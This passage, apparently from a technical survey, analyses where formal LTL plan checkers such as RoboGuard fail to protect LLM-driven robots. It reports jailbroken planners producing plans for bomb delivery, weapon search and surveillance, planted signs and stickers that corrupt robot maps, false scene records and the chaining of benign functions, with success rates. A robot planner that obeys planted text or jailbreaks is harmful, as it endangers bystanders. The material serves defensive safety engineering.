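Both guarantees assume that new sentences come from the same source as the ones used to set the thresholds. An attacker who chooses a sentence because the translator handles it badly breaks that assumption. *SCP-NL2TL* includes a filter for unfamiliar sentences, but a hostile request can be ordinary, like the one about the red box.

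Agreement is also weak evidence when every attempt makes the same mistake, such as when all five formulas leave out the hammer. If at least one formula includes it, a checker could enforce every prohibition that appears in any of the five, but it would reject more harmless plans and take longer because of the extra model calls.

### Testing the formula on example plans

A formula's meaning is easier to see from what it accepts. VLTL-Bench, the benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, supplies sequences that ought to satisfy each requirement and sequences that ought to violate it, and checks whether the translated formula sorts them correctly. A safety engineer could do the same with plans. Each of the faulty formulas above fails such a test:

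| Formula | Plan that it should reject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No visit to region 2, no inspection of the knife | Find the hammer and report where it is to someone who wants a weapon | accepted |
| After seeing a pedestrian, eventually stop | See a pedestrian, drive on for ten steps, stop | accepted |
| After going to the exit, eventually make some other call | Go to the exit, send a message, stay there | accepted |

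The tests take little compute because they run on the automaton, without a language model. People also don't have to read formulas, since an operator who can't interpret a nested "until" can still tell that a robot shouldn't park in front of a fire exit.

Writing the examples takes the most work. VLTL-Bench comes with its sequences, but a newly mapped building has none, so a program would have to generate them from general patterns, such as a visit to each region that contains a person. Tests also cover only the cases that someone thought of. An engineer who forgot, when writing the rules, that hammers can be weapons will probably forget it again when writing the tests, which is a good reason to give the two jobs to different people.

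## False data and planted text in the robot's surroundings

Even a specification that translates the safety rules perfectly can protect the wrong place, because it covers only what is on the map. RoboGuard's root-of-trust model never receives the user's prompt, but it uses the same semantic map as the planner. Anyone who can change that map can influence both the plan and the formula the plan must satisfy.

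The Jackal robot that Ravichandran and colleagues used builds its map using a laser scanner and a camera that records colour and depth. An object detector turns the images into entries such as `person_2` or `knife_1`, and other software computes where the robot can drive. The planner can also add to the map by calling `inspect`, which sends a question about an object to a vision-language model and may store the answer. RoboGuard then gives the whole map to the root-of-trust model as text.

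### A person who is missing from the map

In the two-region example, a person is in region 2 and the only rule is to keep away from people. The table shows what happens with a correct map and with two false ones.

| Where the map places the person | Formula | `goto(region_1)` | `goto(region_2)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 2 (correct) | `G ¬goto(region_2)` | accepted | rejected |
| Nowhere | no restriction | accepted | accepted |
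| Region 1 | `G ¬goto(region_1)` | rejected | accepted |

In every row, the root-of-trust model correctly translates the rule for the map it is given, and the automaton correctly applies the resulting formula. With either false map, the robot may still drive to the person, and this would not contradict RoboGuard's theorem.

In the last row, even the fallback is unsafe. When the checker rejects a trip to region 1, the algorithm returns `G ¬goto(region_1)` ("never go to region 1") as the robot's new goal, which the robot can satisfy by driving to region 2.

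A map can also lack a person without any attack, as it did in the collision test on the real Jackal before the robot had detected anyone. An attacker who kept the detector from recognising that person would have left them unprotected for longer.

Iranmanesh and Liu found in *Not What You Asked For* (2026) that printed text can put false entries into a robot's map. They simulated a household robot that had to fetch an object, and placed a sticker bearing the object's name along its route. In 40 of 59 trials, the robot picked up the wrong thing. It usually took the sticker itself, but in three trials it took a knife that was in front of the sticker.

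The sticker caused the image classifier to mislabel the object, and the false label stayed in the robot's map. In several trials, the robot kept exploring for some seconds before returning to collect the object. The test included no formal checker. A checker that used this map would not have stopped the robot from taking the knife, even with a rule such as `G ¬pick(knife)`, because the map recorded the knife as the object the user wanted.

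Adding more stages of checking does not protect against false data if they all use the same record of the scene. In RuleGraph, the system from *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, the rule writer, the planner and the program that tests whether each action is possible all share one record. All the attacks in RuleGraph's tests failed, but they came through the user's instructions and left the record intact.

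### Text that acts as an instruction to the checker

Planted text might also influence the root-of-trust model directly, because language models don't reliably separate data from instructions. If a planted phrase reached the map, the model might follow it and leave out a restriction, even if the map showed the person's location correctly.

This is an inference from RoboGuard's design. Ravichandran and colleagues did not test it, since the attackers in their study could at most read the map.

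Planted text would most likely reach the root-of-trust model through the `inspect` function, which queries a vision-language model. The detector adds only short object names to the map, but the vision-language model can return whole sentences, including text from a sign. The planner also writes the question, so a jailbroken planner could influence the answer, and the user's prompt could then affect the formula through the map. A designer could prevent this by keeping free-text answers out of the root-of-trust model's copy of the map.

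A planted instruction can only work on a checker that uses a language model to read the map. A false map entry is harder to defend against because it can cause errors in any checker that relies on the map, even if experts wrote the checker's formulas. For example, the safety chip's rule against picking up a phone works only if the robot has labelled the phone correctly.

### Planted signs and indirect environmental jailbreaks

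Several groups have tested planted text on robot planners, though never with a formal plan checker in place.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, studied attackers who cannot speak or type to the robot but can put text where its camera will see it. The researchers call this an indirect environmental jailbreak. Their benchmark has 3,957 harmful tasks in 544 scenes from simulated homes. They added the text to the camera images digitally and gave the images to six vision-language models acting as planners. GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded.

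The attack succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL, 59% against GPT-4o, 56% against Gemini 2.0, 32% against DeepSeek-VL2, 30% against GLM-4.5 and 21% against Claude 3.5. It made almost no difference whether the text was on a wall, a table, the floor or the camera lens.

In a comparison of attack methods, plain harmful requests also succeeded more often when the researchers put them in the scene (57%) than when they put them in the user's prompt (29%). This may be because developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users, while the models treat text in a scene as information about the scene.

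Li and colleagues tested two existing defences against the attack, which deceived the planner. Neither defence was a formal checker. The guard model Qwen3Guard reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 52%, and a defence called SAP reduced it to 65%. The planners wrote their plans as lists of actions, which software then turned into function calls, so a plan checker could have tested the plans. The study did not use a physical robot.

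Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to change the decisions of drones and vehicles. One sign was meant to make a drone land on an unsafe roof, another to make a car ignore pedestrians, and a third to make a drone follow the wrong car. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
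|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, often made the wrong choice even when no sign was present, so the signs account for only part of its high rates.

The researchers also printed signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle while a second vehicle blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to drive on in about 4% of cases. It chose to drive on in 88% of cases with a sign on the vehicle in front and in 92.5% with a sign off to the side. In one response, GPT-4o mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

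The signs caused errors in the decision-making model in the landing and driving tests, and in the model that judges whether a detected car matches a description in the tracking test. The second kind of error is more dangerous for a plan checker because it can put a false label in the map that the checker uses.

### False facts in place of orders

A planner that ignores every planted order still relies on the description of the scene it receives. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the user's request unchanged and altered a few of the records that describe the scene to the planner, such as an object's location or what the robot can do with it. They call this environment state-text injection. The altered text contained no competing order for the planner to refuse.

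The researchers tested three models in three simulated environments. They counted only tasks that the robot completed when it was not under attack, and they measured planning and execution separately.

| Planner | Plan adopts the attacker's goal | Robot achieves that goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 46% |

About half of the attacks failed during execution even with the two most easily deceived planners, for example because the robot could not reach an object or the plan included an impossible action.

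In a simulated home, one of three environments, GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in 7% of cases when the researchers wrote it as an order and in 48% when they wrote it as false facts. For Qwen-3.6-Plus, the figures were 6% and 100%. Planted orders worked much more often in the other two environments, so these models were not immune to them. But the comparison suggests that training a planner to ignore orders in its surroundings would leave it vulnerable to false information.

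Liu, Wang and colleagues also gave false records to the planner of a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk a fixed route and return. The robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. This robot's planner received no camera images, and the researchers wrote its description of the scene by hand.

The study therefore measures the effect of false records once they reach the planner, not how easily an attacker could get them there. The attack misled a planner that had no formal checker. If a checker had read the same records, its formulas might have been wrong too.

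### What the checker blocks when the map is true

Planted text can mislead a planner without changing the map, for instance when the planner receives camera images directly. A sign in such an image can change the plan but not the formula, so it gives the attacker no more power over the checker than a jailbreak does. If a person is in region 2 and the sign causes the planner to send the robot there, the checker rejects the plan. The same applies if an attacker inserts false records only into the planner's copy of the map.

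The blocked vehicle in CHAI is a good example of what a checker could add. The rule might be

`G (obstacle_ahead → ¬drive_forward)`

with a laser scanner setting `obstacle_ahead`. The scanner can't read signs, so the checker would reject the command to drive on, however persuasive the sign was. It would have to test each command just before the vehicle moved, because `obstacle_ahead` changes along the way.

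The checker would still accept any plan that broke no rule, so a sign could send the robot to a safe place where nobody wanted it. *AuthGuard-R* addresses this kind of attack.

### Protecting the map

Ravichandran and colleagues write that "perception safeguards" are needed because the robot's map could be compromised. RoboGuard does not include them. Designers have several options, but each leaves the robot open to some attacks.

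The simplest defense is to allow only labels from a closed list, such as "person", "chair" and "knife". A planted sentence then can't reach the root-of-trust model through a label. The list doesn't stop false labels, however, because the sticker attack needed only the name of an ordinary household object, which would be on the list.

The type of detector matters more for that attack. Iranmanesh and Liu had to add a text-sensitive classifier to their robot because, by their account, its original detector does not respond to printed text. They chose it to represent newer robots, which often use such classifiers to recognise objects that users describe in their own words. Giving up this ability for safety makes a robot less flexible.

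Another option is to give the checker its own sensors. If the checker forbids a region whenever any sensor detects a person there, an attacker has to deceive all of them. This works best when the sensors fail in different ways. Two cameras that feed the same model will probably misread the same sign, whereas a laser scanner would at least detect an object, though it might not identify it. In the sticker tests, the robot's data on shapes and positions stayed correct while the labels were wrong, so a scanner could have confirmed that there was an object to pick up but probably not that it was a knife.

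Iranmanesh and Liu suggest a cheaper version, in which the robot stores a label only after confirming it from several viewpoints. If a sticker deceives the classifier from one viewpoint with probability q, and the errors are independent, it does so from all k viewpoints with probability

qᵏ

For q = 0.7 and k = 3, this is about 0.34. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the same sticker is visible each time. In Burbano and colleagues' simulated landing test, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and lighting kept changing. Extra viewpoints may therefore help much less than the formula implies.

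Other robots can also provide independent observations. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes an attacker that hid an object from a learned map by overwriting that part of the scene with something ordinary. A trust-based safeguard restored the object to the map. Such a safeguard could protect a shared map from a dishonest robot, but it would probably not help if every robot's camera picked up the same deceptive sign.

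Provenance tracking records where each entry in the map came from, such as a laser scan, an image or the operator's own survey. Liu, Wang and colleagues list it as future work, and Iranmanesh and Liu note that their robot lacked it. They propose that the robot treat a label as untrusted if it came from an image containing printed text, and look for a second confirmation before storing it.

Knowing where an entry came from isn't enough to establish that it's true, since the sticker's false label really did come from the robot's camera. A robot also can't ignore everything with writing on it. In a 2026 conference presentation of *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues note that robots need to read stop signs and ask how a robot could tell which signs are legitimate. Their paper adds that authenticating instructions works in closed settings, such as a household with a few known members, but not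 on a public street.

A checker could avoid part of this problem by letting untrusted text add restrictions but never remove them. For example, a sign could close a wet corridor but could not reopen one that the operator had closed. However, planted text could then cause false alarms.

The remaining option is to treat unknown areas as forbidden. For region 2, the rule would be

`G (goto(region_2) → cleared(region_2))`

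where `cleared(region_2)` is true only if the robot has examined the region recently and found nobody there. This protects people in places that the robot has not yet examined. It does not protect someone whom the detector overlooked, because the robot would record that person's region as cleared.

A strict version of the rule would also make exploration difficult. The Jackal's function for mapping a region drives the robot there to look for new objects, so it would have to enter a region before clearing it. In the collision test, which started with an empty map, the rule would have blocked both the attack and any harmless search of the building. A robot that can examine the next region from its edge could advance one region at a time, though more slowly.

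People also move, so a region should not stay cleared for long. Iranmanesh and Liu similarly propose that the robot rerun its classifier just before grasping an object. This would catch an outdated entry, but it probably would not have stopped their own attack, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object and the same classifier would have read it again.

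## Harm that the checker's vocabulary cannot name

Even with correct formulas and an accurate map, a checker can accept a harmful plan if none of its atomic propositions describes what makes the plan harmful. Rewriting the formulas doesn't help, because they can only use the propositions the checker has.

### Same description, same verdict

Suppose a robot could carry out the same plan π in two situations, s₁ and s₂. Let τ(π, s) be the trace that the checker builds for the plan in situation s. If

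τ(π, s₁) = τ(π, s₂)

then for every formula φ over those propositions,

τ(π, s₁) ⊨ φ if and only if τ(π, s₂) ⊨ φ

This follows from the definition of LTLf, because whether a formula holds depends only on the propositions in the trace.

RoboGuard writes its formulas from the map, so it has no information to distinguish the two situations unless they look different on the map.

Suppose a plan would cause harm in a share h of the situations that fit the same description in the checker's vocabulary. A checker that accepts the plan allows all the harmful cases, while one that rejects it also blocks the harmless share, 1 − h. A designer can choose between these errors, but no formula in that vocabulary avoids both.

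The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the kettle are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A checker whose only relevant proposition is `pour(kettle)` has to treat the two alike. If it also had a proposition for what is under the spout, the rule could be

`G (pour(kettle) → above(mug) ∧ ¬above(hand))`

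### A bomb or a parcel

When the Go2 robot dog delivers something on its back, the plan is two calls:

`walking(distance=+1), sit_down()`

The same two calls can deliver a parcel or take a bomb to whoever is nearby. Robey and colleagues note that a request to deliver a bomb is harmful only if the robot is carrying one. None of the functions in the Go2's API reports what is on its back, so a checker limited to these functions would have to accept both deliveries or reject both.

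The missing rule is easy to write:

`G ¬(carrying_bomb ∧ walking)`

The difficulty is that the robot cannot find out whether `carrying_bomb` is true.

The Go2's movement calls also don't name places. Robey and colleagues wrote a short piece of code for each of their seven harmful behaviours. The code for blocking an emergency exit is the same as the code for entering a keep-out zone, and both make the robot walk forward one metre. The code for knocking over a shelf and the code for walking into a person also match, and both switch off obstacle avoidance. A rule against switching it off would reject both plans. To reject the other two without banning every one-metre walk, the checker would need information about where the robot would end up.

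The Jackal's planner uses named destinations, as in `goto(exit)`, so a rule for the Jackal can refer to the exit. An engineer who chooses between `walking(distance)` and `goto(place)` for an API therefore also decides what later safety rules can refer to.

### When only the purpose differs

The bomb and the parcel differ physically, so better equipment might tell them apart. In other cases, a harmful request differs from a harmless one only in why the user wants the task done. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested such cases with five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl. They added either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as making a dog sick, and left the task, the objects and the scene unchanged.

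The robot ran on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. It completed the task in 97% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95–97% of runs with a harmful one. Such a model produces no plan to check. But a language-model planner could write the same plan for either reason, and since the map would also be the same, a plan checker would have to return the same result for both.

The difference between the two cases is in the user's words. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied it. A plan checker never receives the user's words, so an attacker cannot influence its verdict by rewording a request, but the checker also has no information about the reason for the request.

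A filter on the request could supply some of this information. The three guard models that Karne and Balaji tested flagged 92–98% of instructions that stated the harm, but only 0–6% of those that implied it. The researchers then reset the filters' thresholds using harmless robot instructions. With 1–3% of harmless instructions wrongly flagged, 50–90% of the implied-harm runs still ended with the task done and no warning. These rates come from one kitchen and 51 reasons, so they may not hold elsewhere. If a user gives no reason, a filter has even less information to use.

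### Free text in function calls

On the Jackal, the question in an `inspect` call and the message in an `answer` call are free text. A proposition such as `inspect(shelf)` records the function and the object but not the question.

In Robey and colleagues' warehouse example, the jailbroken planner had the robot inspect a shelf, with a query about how to push it over. A warehouse worker might have the robot inspect the same shelf to check for room for another box. With `inspect(shelf)` as the only proposition, the checker can't distinguish these requests. The Go2 has the same problem because it uses the same two calls, one to take a picture and one to ask a question about it, whether the user is looking for keys or weapons.

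A robot can do harm by answering a question without moving, as the jailbroken Jackal did when it named a spot for the bomb. Prohibitions on entering regions or inspecting objects, like those in RoboGuard's published example, don't apply to `answer`, so a plan containing only that call would pass. The robot may not need to look around first, because the map given to the planner already shows where people are.

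RoboGuard still stopped most of the bomb attempts in its developers' tests. Only about five of the simulated RoboPAIR attacks succeeded, so at least about 25 of the 30 bomb runs must have failed. Most of those plans probably included a trip or an inspection that the formulas prohibited. If so, the formulas blocked the plans because of what the robot would do before answering, and would not have caught the answer alone.

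The Go2 robot's spoken replies aren't function calls, so a checker that examines only function calls misses them. Robey and colleagues gave the robot five codewords to keep secret, then tried to extract each one five times by direct request and five times with a hand-written jailbreak. The robot refused all 25 direct requests but revealed the codeword in all 25 jailbreak attempts.

Designers could close this gap by banning `answer`, but then the robot could not report whether the microscope is on. They could instead have a language model read each message and set a proposition such as `harmful_answer`, but the verdict would then depend on wording again.

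A fixed list of questions and replies is more robust. It could allow "is there space on this shelf?" and leave out any question about toppling it. But some useful replies are also dangerous. For example, the correct reply to "which room has people in it?" could help either a rescue worker or a bomber.

The designer could also remove people from the planner's copy of the map and keep them in the checker's copy. The planner then couldn't reveal a location it had never received. But it also couldn't deliver a message to anyone, and it could still locate people if it were allowed to inspect the rooms.

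### What each RoboPAIR behaviour would require

Robey and colleagues publish a successful Jackal plan for each behaviour in their attack set. The table compares what a precise rule would have to include with what the Jackal's API and map provide, and gives a broader ban that could be used instead.

| Behaviour | What a precise rule must mention | Available on the Jackal? | Broader ban and its cost |
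|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb detonation | The robot's load, or the content of its answer | No | Never approach people. Prevents a delivery to them but not an answer that names a target. No parcels or messages for anyone. |
| Emergency exit | The robot standing at the exit | Yes, if the map labels the exit | Never go to an exit. Works, but the robot can't check that exits are clear. |
| Weapon search | The user's purpose | No | Never inspect possible weapons. Misses objects that the robot finds by mapping. No help with finding tools. |
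| Warehouse assistant | Pushing the shelf, and a person behind it | Partly: the shelf, but not the push | Never approach shelves. Works, but the robot can't check stock. |
| Keep-out zone | The zone | Yes, if the map marks it | None needed |
| Covert surveillance | The question asked about a person | Partly: the person, but not the question | Never inspect people. Prevents the close look, but the robot can't check whether someone is hurt. |
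| Human collision | Speed and distance from the person | Partly: the person's location, but not the robot's speed | Never approach people. Works if the person is on the map. No parcels or messages for anyone. |

The Jackal's vocabulary can express a precise rule only for the exit and the keep-out zone. For the other five, a checker has to rely on a broader ban, and two of those bans still allow part of the behaviour.

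The weapon search is one harm that the checker's vocabulary cannot name. In the published example, the robot drove to a shelf and mapped the area, and its vision system added a hammer to the map. The planner then reported the hammer in an answer. It never called `inspect` on the hammer, so every step would have satisfied the rule `G ¬inspect(hammer_1)`.

A longer list of dangerous objects would not solve the problem either. The jailbroken Jackal also suggested using desks and chairs as weapons. A ban on everything heavy enough to hurt someone would include chairs, but finding a seat was one of the safe tasks in RoboGuard's tests.

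The Jackal has no function for pushing things or driving fast, so the warehouse and collision plans both ended with an answer announcing the harmful act. Whether anyone got hurt would have depended on how the controller carried out `goto` when the destination was a shelf or a person. A controller that always stopped at a safe distance would remove much of this danger and still let the robot deliver a message.

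### Allowing or refusing by default

RoboGuard's formulas are mostly prohibitions, and the checker accepts any plan that no formula forbids. Security engineers call this default-allow. A plan therefore passes the check if nobody has named the hazard it creates.

In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a default-allow system can miss. They collected 100 runs of a simulated household robot, 52 of them unsafe, and checked them with expert-written rules in the rule matcher AgentSpec. The rules used propositions such as `near_danger_zone` and `carrying_liquid`, and a run counted as safe unless a rule flagged one of its steps. The rules never flagged a safe run, but they missed 35 of the 52 unsafe ones.

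The researchers then had a program revise the rules using people's labels for the runs. In each round, it looked for propositions that were true in the missed unsafe runs but not in the safe ones, and added conditions or exceptions to match. After five rounds, the rules missed only three unsafe runs and wrongly flagged four safe ones.

The program worked with a fixed library of propositions, so at least 32 of the 35 original misses were due to the rules, not the vocabulary. An engineer whose checker misses hazards should therefore first see whether its existing propositions can express them. The three remaining misses may need new propositions, or just more rounds, since the program was still improving when it reached its limit. The result may also somewhat overstate how well the revised rules work, because the counts cover every unsafe run in the collection, which suggests that the researchers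 tested the rules at least partly on runs used to revise them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rules depends on how rich the library is.

The opposite policy, default-deny, rejects every call that isn't on a list of permitted ones. As a formula, with c₁ to cₖ as the permitted calls, it is

`G (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₖ)`

With an allowlist, forgetting something may prevent the robot from doing a task instead of endangering someone. If the operator leaves a hammer off the list, the robot can't inspect it. If a software update adds a function, the planner can't use it until somebody lists it. An allowlist for the Go2 that omitted the call for switching off obstacle avoidance would have stopped the attack that used it, even if the engineer had never thought of that attack.

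The policy is inconvenient for a robot that explores, because every newly found room or object is off the list until someone approves it. A language model could approve them, but then a mistaken approval would let a hazard through, just as a missing prohibition does now.

An allowlist also can't separate two uses of one permitted call. It is a formula over the same propositions as any other, so the argument from identical descriptions applies to it. A delivery robot's list has to include `walking` and `sit_down`, and those two calls let the robot deliver a bomb as well as a parcel. Any list that permits `answer` without restricting the text also permits an answer that names a target.

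### Adding propositions that a sensor can establish

The obvious remedy is to expand the checker's vocabulary, and *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of robots' safety reasoning, offers a way to find what is missing. It links each cause of a hazard to a robot action and to the object properties that determine whether the action is dangerous. If the action is starting a microwave, one such property might be whether the bowl inside is metal. A designer could analyze each of the robot's functions this way and add a proposition for each property that matters.

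A checker needs a longer list of propositions once the robot works outside a single building. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) presents LatentHarm, a collection of tasks in 26 environments, most of them public places or workplaces. The instructions are ordinary, and whether they are safe to follow depends on the scene. A checker for a robot working across these environments would need propositions for the relevant features of each one. The CORE system of Ravichandran and colleagues avoids part of this work because it needs no map of named objects, but it can only restrict where the robot goes.

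A new proposition is useful only if something can establish whether it is true. Speed and distance are good candidates because a robot can measure both. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, learned limits on such quantities from recordings of acceptable driving and of robots that people steered along pavements. One of the learned rules was

`G (min_clearance ≥ 0.48 m)`

which keeps the robot about half a metre from obstacles. Used as a filter on a simulated driver's actions, the rules learned from driving reduced collisions from 14 to 4. Limits like these could help a checker distinguish driving up to someone from driving into them, which the Jackal's `goto(person)` cannot do.

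Even learned rules depend on someone deciding what to look for. The recordings contained only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers altered them to create bad examples, such as by making the vehicle speed or follow too closely. The rules learned from the pavement recordings detected 46% of the violations in the hardest category with the altered examples, and none without them. Nukapotula and colleagues limit their guarantee to the learned formula and the kinds of norms they modelled. A robot could carry a bomb while satisfying rules about speed and distance.

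For the bomb, a scale in the robot's back could establish that it is carrying something, but a parcel and a bomb can weigh the same. A more practical source is a person who screens the load and then sets a proposition:

`G (walking → no_load ∨ screened_load)`

By default, this rule stops the robot from walking with any unscreened load, so it blocks a bomb but also every parcel that nobody has had time to check. The protection depends on how reliable the screening is, and an attacker can defeat it by setting `screened_load` or swapping the load after screening.

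Each added proposition is also another thing that the robot can get wrong. If a checker uses 20 propositions and each is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are correct with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Not every error changes a verdict, but the robot could pour onto someone's hand if `above(mug)` is wrongly marked true, and it would not pour at all if `above(hand)` is wrongly marked true. Designers therefore tend to use a small, fixed vocabulary. *STeP* (2026), which uses temporal logic to specify what a robot should do, lists its fixed library of propositions among its limitations.

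## Permitted steps that add up to harm

A plan can also do harm even when the checker has a proposition for every step and each step is harmless on its own. A household robot has to be able to pick up a phone, put things in the oven and turn the oven on. But if it puts the phone in the oven and turns the oven on, the phone heats up until its battery catches fire.

### Why bans on single actions permit every combination

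Suppose that every rule concerns one call at a time, as `G ¬goto(region_2)` does. Joined together, such rules have the form

`G ψ`

where ψ is a condition on a single step and contains no time operators. Suppose also that the propositions describe only actions, as they do in RoboGuard, so that exactly one proposition is true at each step of a plan a₁, …, aₙ. By the definition of G,

(a₁, …, aₙ) ⊨ G ψ if and only if aᵢ ⊨ ψ for every i

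If a checker tests each call separately, its result does not depend on the order of the calls or on what else is in the plan. Any sequence of calls that pass individually will also pass, however long it is. With k permitted calls there are kⁿ plans of n steps, and the checker accepts all of them. The same is true of an allowlist. Rules of this kind can stop a harmful combination only by banning one of its steps.

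LTL can express more than that. For two different calls a and b, the formula

`G (a → G ¬b)`

forbids b at any time after a and leaves each call available without the other. But somebody has to think of the pair. RoboGuard's root-of-trust model is free to write such formulas. The standing instructions that Ravichandran and colleagues gave it suggest a formula for only one kind of rule about sequences, the rule against blocking a place. Their example of a complete constraint bans a single call.

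### Combining the Go2's functions

A robot limited to a fixed list of ordinary functions can still do harm. Robey and colleagues found that they could build all seven of their harmful behaviours for the Go2 robot dog from its 24 existing functions. Covert surveillance took four function calls, which made the robot step back, lie down, take a picture and report any people in it. An owner might reasonably ask for any of these steps, or for all four.

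The researchers then wrote short functions that called the existing ones, and read the new functions aloud to the robot inside their hand-written jailbreak template. This attack succeeded in all 35 trials, while the template with an ordinary request succeeded in 31 of 35. The Go2 had no plan checker, so the result is evidence only about the functions and the planner.

With 24 functions, there are

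24⁴ = 331,776

sequences of four calls, before counting arguments such as how far to walk. An engineer who reviewed one sequence per second without a break would need almost four days for these and about three months for the sequences of five. The checker itself has no such difficulty, because it tests only the plan it receives. The work falls on whoever writes the rules, and much of it can't be done from a list at all, since the harm in a sequence often depends on where the robot performs it.

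There is little direct evidence on how formal checkers handle this kind of harm. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (March 2026) reports that VeriSafe, the verifier made for phone apps, reduced the share of attacks that got past the defences only from 93.2% to 76.5%.

### Three rules for a phone and an oven

Suppose a household robot has a function `pick(item)`, which picks something up, and a function `place(location)`, which puts down whatever the robot is holding. The planner proposes:

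`open(oven), pick(phone), place(oven), close(oven), turn_on(oven)`

If the rules cover only single calls, the plan passes unless the designer bans one of these five. The robot could then no longer bring people their phones, or no longer cook, depending on which call was banned.

A rule about the order of actions can be more selective:

`G (pick(phone) → ((¬place(oven) U place(elsewhere)) ∨ G ¬place(oven)))`

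Here `place(elsewhere)` is true when the robot puts something down anywhere except in the oven. After picking up the phone, the robot may not put anything in the oven until it has put the phone down somewhere else. The plan breaks this rule at its third step. The checker can find the violation without any information about the kitchen because the formula refers only to calls.

The third option is a rule about the resulting state:

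`G ¬(in(phone, oven) ∧ on(oven))`

The phone must never be inside a running oven. The table compares the three rules on five plans, assuming that `in(phone, oven)` is also true when the phone is on something inside the oven.

| Plan | Single-call rules that permit every call | Order rule | State rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the phone, put it in the oven, turn the oven on | accepted | rejected | rejected |
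| Turn on an oven in which someone has left a phone | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Put a tray with a phone on it in the oven, turn the oven on | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Put the phone in a cold oven and leave it there | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Put a pizza in the oven, turn the oven on | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The order rule misses two dangerous plans and blocks an odd but harmless one. It infers the phone's location from the robot's own calls, which fails when someone else moves the phone or when the phone travels on a tray.

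The state rule gets all five right. It has the same form, `G ψ`, as a ban on a single call, but the proof above does not apply to it because its propositions describe the kitchen, whose state at any step includes the effects of earlier steps. The rule therefore allows `turn_on(oven)` after loading a pizza but not after loading a phone.

Catching every unsafe route matters because a planner may try again after a rejection. Dantas and colleagues describe a test of software agents that handled customer transactions, in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept looking for other unsafe routes to the same goal. The study tested two open models and no robots, and nobody has replicated it. But a robot's planner that revises its plan after each rejection could behave similarly,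 and an order rule would leave some unsafe routes open.

Neither formula limits how long something may last. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for household and other robots, separates rules that require an action within a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps, from rules about states and rules about order. Like the rule about eventually stopping for a pedestrian, the formula `G (on(stove) → F ¬on(stove))` sets no deadline, so it accepts a plan that heats an empty pan for an hour before turning the stove off.

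### What a state rule depends on

To test a state rule before the robot moves, the checker has to work out what the kitchen will look like after each call. It starts from the current state s₀, which it takes from the map, and applies a model T of what each call does:

sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

If the robot is holding the phone when the plan calls `place(oven)`, the model sets `in(phone, oven)` to true. RoboGuard has no such model, so an engineer would have to add one. An error in s₀ or T can then reverse the verdict. For example, if the robot has never detected the phone on the tray, the state rule accepts the plan, as the order rule does.

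In a test from *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The safe plan removed the can first. The unsafe plan started heating without touching the can, so no rule about handling metal would have caught it. A rule against running the microwave with metal inside would reject the unsafe plan and allow the safe one, provided that the checker knows the can is there.

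In the simulated version, where the metal object was a spoon, the planner corrected its plan on the second attempt after receiving the violation found by a formal check. With feedback from a language model judge instead, it failed on all three attempts. Across a larger set of tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as both planner and judge, the judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. The simulator gave the formal check the state of every object, an advantage that a real robot lacks.

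State rules are also harder to write. Zhan and colleagues had language models translate English safety rules into LTL and counted how many formulas were equivalent to the correct ones.

| Model | State rules | Order rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.9% | 94.9% |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones do better. GPT-5.5 got 71.4% right over both kinds of rule, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5. The models translated unconditional bans well and had most trouble with conditional ones, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby". The phone rule is also conditional. A designer who relies on a model to write the formulas therefore gets the least reliable translations for conditional rules, which cover the most routes.

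Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem in their own reference formulas by having experts write rule templates for types of object, such as "liquid" or "sophisticated electronics". A program then filled in the objects present in each scene, so nobody had to anticipate the specific combination of coffee and a laptop.

Even a correct state rule can miss harm that occurs between the steps of a plan. Zhan and colleagues give two examples: a phone risks getting wet, and a lit candle comes too close to paper. They could detect these hazards only by running the actions in a simulator. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, 90% of the written plans were safe, but only 67% of the executed runs were. The two figures come from different simulators and tasks, so execution may account for only part of the gap. The researchers checked only a sample of possible runs, which can miss violations and gives no formal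 guarantee.

### Harm split between two plans

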